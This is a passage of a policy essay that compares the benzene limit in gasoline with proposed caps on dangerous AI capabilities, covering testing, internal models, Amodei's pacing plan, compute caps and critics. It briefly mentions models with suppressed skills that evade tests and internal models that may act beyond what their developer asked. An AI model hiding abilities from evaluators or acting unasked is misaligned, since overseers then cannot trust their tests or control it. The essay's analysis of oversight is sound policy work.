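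| Freedom to choose a method | Yes, if the test can detect suppressed skills |
| Reports on plans before the limit applies | Yes |
| A bad result presumed when a test is missing | Yes |
| A maximum that credits can't satisfy | Yes, for each model and not as a yearly average |
| Extra time for small refiners | No, because a small developer's model can be as dangerous |
| Averages, credits, banking and deficits | No |

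The European limit on petrol is a better model for AI than the American one, because no tank of petrol may legally exceed it. But giving up the trading that the American rule allows makes a limit more expensive. By the EPA's estimates, it would nearly double the cost of limiting benzene.

### Objections to limiting models

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht objects to the whole approach. The abilities that make a model a good tutor for children, such as broad knowledge and skill at explaining, also make it useful to criminals. Leicht calls these abilities "fairly inseparable" and argues that under product rules only the harm counts. Each interest group would then seek a restriction on the harm it cares about, and nobody would defend the model as a whole. He would instead regulate inputs, such as who controls computing power and how developers behave, and accept that some preventable harm will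 follow.

The benzene rule meets part of Leicht's objection, because it shows that a product rule can take benefits into account if the law provides for it. The EPA weighed octane, cost and fuel supply against the hazard, and it rejected a limit on total aromatics largely because refiners needed them. Experiments can also test whether a capability is separable, and the filtering studies suggest that knowledge of particular pathogens partly is. But the objection is strong for cyberattack and stronger still for automated research, which is a good reason to limit very few capabilities.

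Ball and Ramakrishnan would aim regulation mainly at companies. Some of the dangers they list don't depend on what any one model can do, such as a company failing to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or an insider sabotaging the company's safety systems. They also compare AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

A second argument is that if strict rules apply only once someone finds a dangerous capability, developers have a reason not to look for one. This is a serious problem for any rule that lets the developer decide what to test. Requiring outside testing, and presuming a bad result when a test is missing, would remove most of that incentive. Developers might still avoid research into better ways of drawing out hidden capabilities.

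A law could regulate both AI companies and their models. The EPA fines refiners and importers for what is in their gasoline. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for companies can include some requirements for models. Regulators could both inspect a company's security and cap a capability in its products.

"Limiting Benzene in Gasoline as a Precedent for Limiting Dangerous Capabilities in AI Models" is most convincing on technical proxies. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released an early version of o1, whose answers improved when it reasoned for longer, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that still beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold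 also covers many ordinary models. The bill's drafters tried to fix this by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million.

A direct test of capability avoids this problem, since it doesn't matter how the model got its skill. But tests also become outdated, as the rapid rise in CyberGym scores shows. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another kind of measure. According to Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, the company wants evolving limits on how capable the most advanced AI becomes relative to people, and points to perplexity as a way of measuring progress. Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of setting no limits.

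In its usual definition, perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one tenth, its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is easy to compute and repeatable once everyone agrees on the text and how to split it into tokens. But it tracks general ability, so a limit based on it would resemble a limit on all aromatics more than a limit on benzene. That may be what OpenAI wants, because it is concerned that people could lose control of AI far beyond their understanding. For someone worried about one kind of weapon, such a limit would block much useful ability for an uncertain gain.

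Much of the harm from any limit on cyber skill would fall on defenders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls AI systems some of the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. According to Parekh, Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its own models found many of them. Verified access would let some defenders keep using a strong model, but it favors large, established organizations. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may not have time to apply.

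### Models from elsewhere

A national limit would not bind foreign developers, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. The Dutch limit on exported fuel cut benzene in Dutch exports, but much of the trade moved to Belgium. AI models cross borders more easily than gasoline. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If foreign developers release open weights that exceed an American ceiling, the ceiling will have delayed public access to the capability by about as long as that lead.

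A delay of some months could still be worth having if a government used it to stockpile treatments or repair software. The delay might also be longer than the current American lead suggests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that limits on American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker models to imitate and less to steal. A limit on what the public can get from a model would reduce imitation but do little about theft.

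Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States would lose little by slowing down, because its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of losing a race between countries, but it does little to address the fear of misuse, because a terrorist needs only one sufficiently capable model that he can download, and that model may well come from the country with less computing power.

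An importing government has fewer options for AI than for fuel. It can require foreign companies that sell access to a hosted model to pass the test, and it can order large domestic websites not to distribute a model that fails. Neither rule stops someone from downloading a copy abroad. An international agreement would help more. According to VandeHei and Allen, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact based on human control of AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the idea. Such a pact would still need to specify something inspectors can measure.

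### Keeping strong models inside the company

Developers can also comply with a limit on the models they sell by keeping models in-house instead. In late November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. VandeHei and Allen write that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, later confirmed parts of this.

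Withholding a model keeps it from customers who would misuse it, but also denies everyone else its benefits. Gasoline in a refinery's storage tank exposes few people to benzene, whereas an unreleased model can run around the clock in a company's data center. The developer can still use the model, most obviously to build a better one. Spies may steal it, and it may do things its developer never asked for.

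The draft clauses would not prevent any of this, because they apply only to models that a company supplies to others. Leicht makes the same complaint about product regulation in general. Extending the ceiling to internal models would be difficult, since researchers need models with dangerous skills to develop safeguards against those skills. Rules on security and permitted uses seem more suitable for internal models.

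### Amodei's plan and its critics

Amodei's plan from November 2026 covers internal models as well as products. It has five parts:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally
- mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with power for the government to block both releases and internal use
- evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee
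- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help to improve the next one
- capability thresholds beyond which a company may not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security

None of these is a content limit. The thresholds come closest, but a developer may cross them if its safeguards are good enough. A refiner may not exceed 1.3 vol%, whatever other safety equipment it has. Allowing developers to cross the thresholds makes sense if safeguards control the danger, but it requires someone to judge whether they do.

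Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Decisions based on such cases would therefore be unprincipled, Westover argues, and companies would face strong pressure to continue. Dangerous models might then receive official approval. The essay was published by the AI Futures Project, which advocates a much longer slowdown. A fixed ceiling on capabilities would leave less to argue about after a model is tested, though much of the argument would move to the choice of test.

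The waiting period requires less judgment because 90 days is easy to measure, but the regulator still has to decide which models are significantly more capable. It would also slow AI progress only a little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, which Lifland expects to delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company keeps to it. Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this will cause a delay of only two or three days because other research continues. These estimates are all very uncertain.

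Others would limit computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a legal cap on the share of its computing power that each company may use for research into stronger models. Auditors would verify how the company divides its computing power among research, customers and other uses. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year a rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Computing power is a physical quantity, so in that respect this cap is closer to the benzene limit than a capability ceiling is. Letting companies trade allowances under the cap would still be risky, because one company could buy them up and advance far more quickly than the others.

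elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer such a cap to a waiting period, and also describe a "freeze", a level of capability above which a company may not use a model for AI research. A freeze is a capability limit for one use. Companies could still sell the model for other work, and programmers would keep a tool that a ceiling on its skill would have taken away. Enforcing it would require inspectors who can see what a company's models are doing.

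David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. In remarks quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses build. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks had already argued in September that companies that want to slow down don't need the government's permission.

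Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down alone, but it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei argues that only a law can make everyone comply. According to Parekh, Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which should spare most small custom models. Lawfare notes that some AI bills apply only to companies with $500 million or more in annual revenue, but that startups dispute whether this frees them from the burden.

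Sacks's criticism is stronger against a capability limit than against Amodei's plan. Exempting small developers makes sense if the aim is to slow the most advanced research, but not if a cheap model trained on virus data could exceed the limit. A trial with 175 people in each group would cost a large developer little but might ruin a small one.

A regulator could reduce that cost by putting the main burden on whoever trains the original model, much as American law puts the benzene limit on refiners and importers instead of gas stations. A business that customizes an approved model with its own sales records would not need a new trial, but a business of any size that adds data on a listed hazard would.
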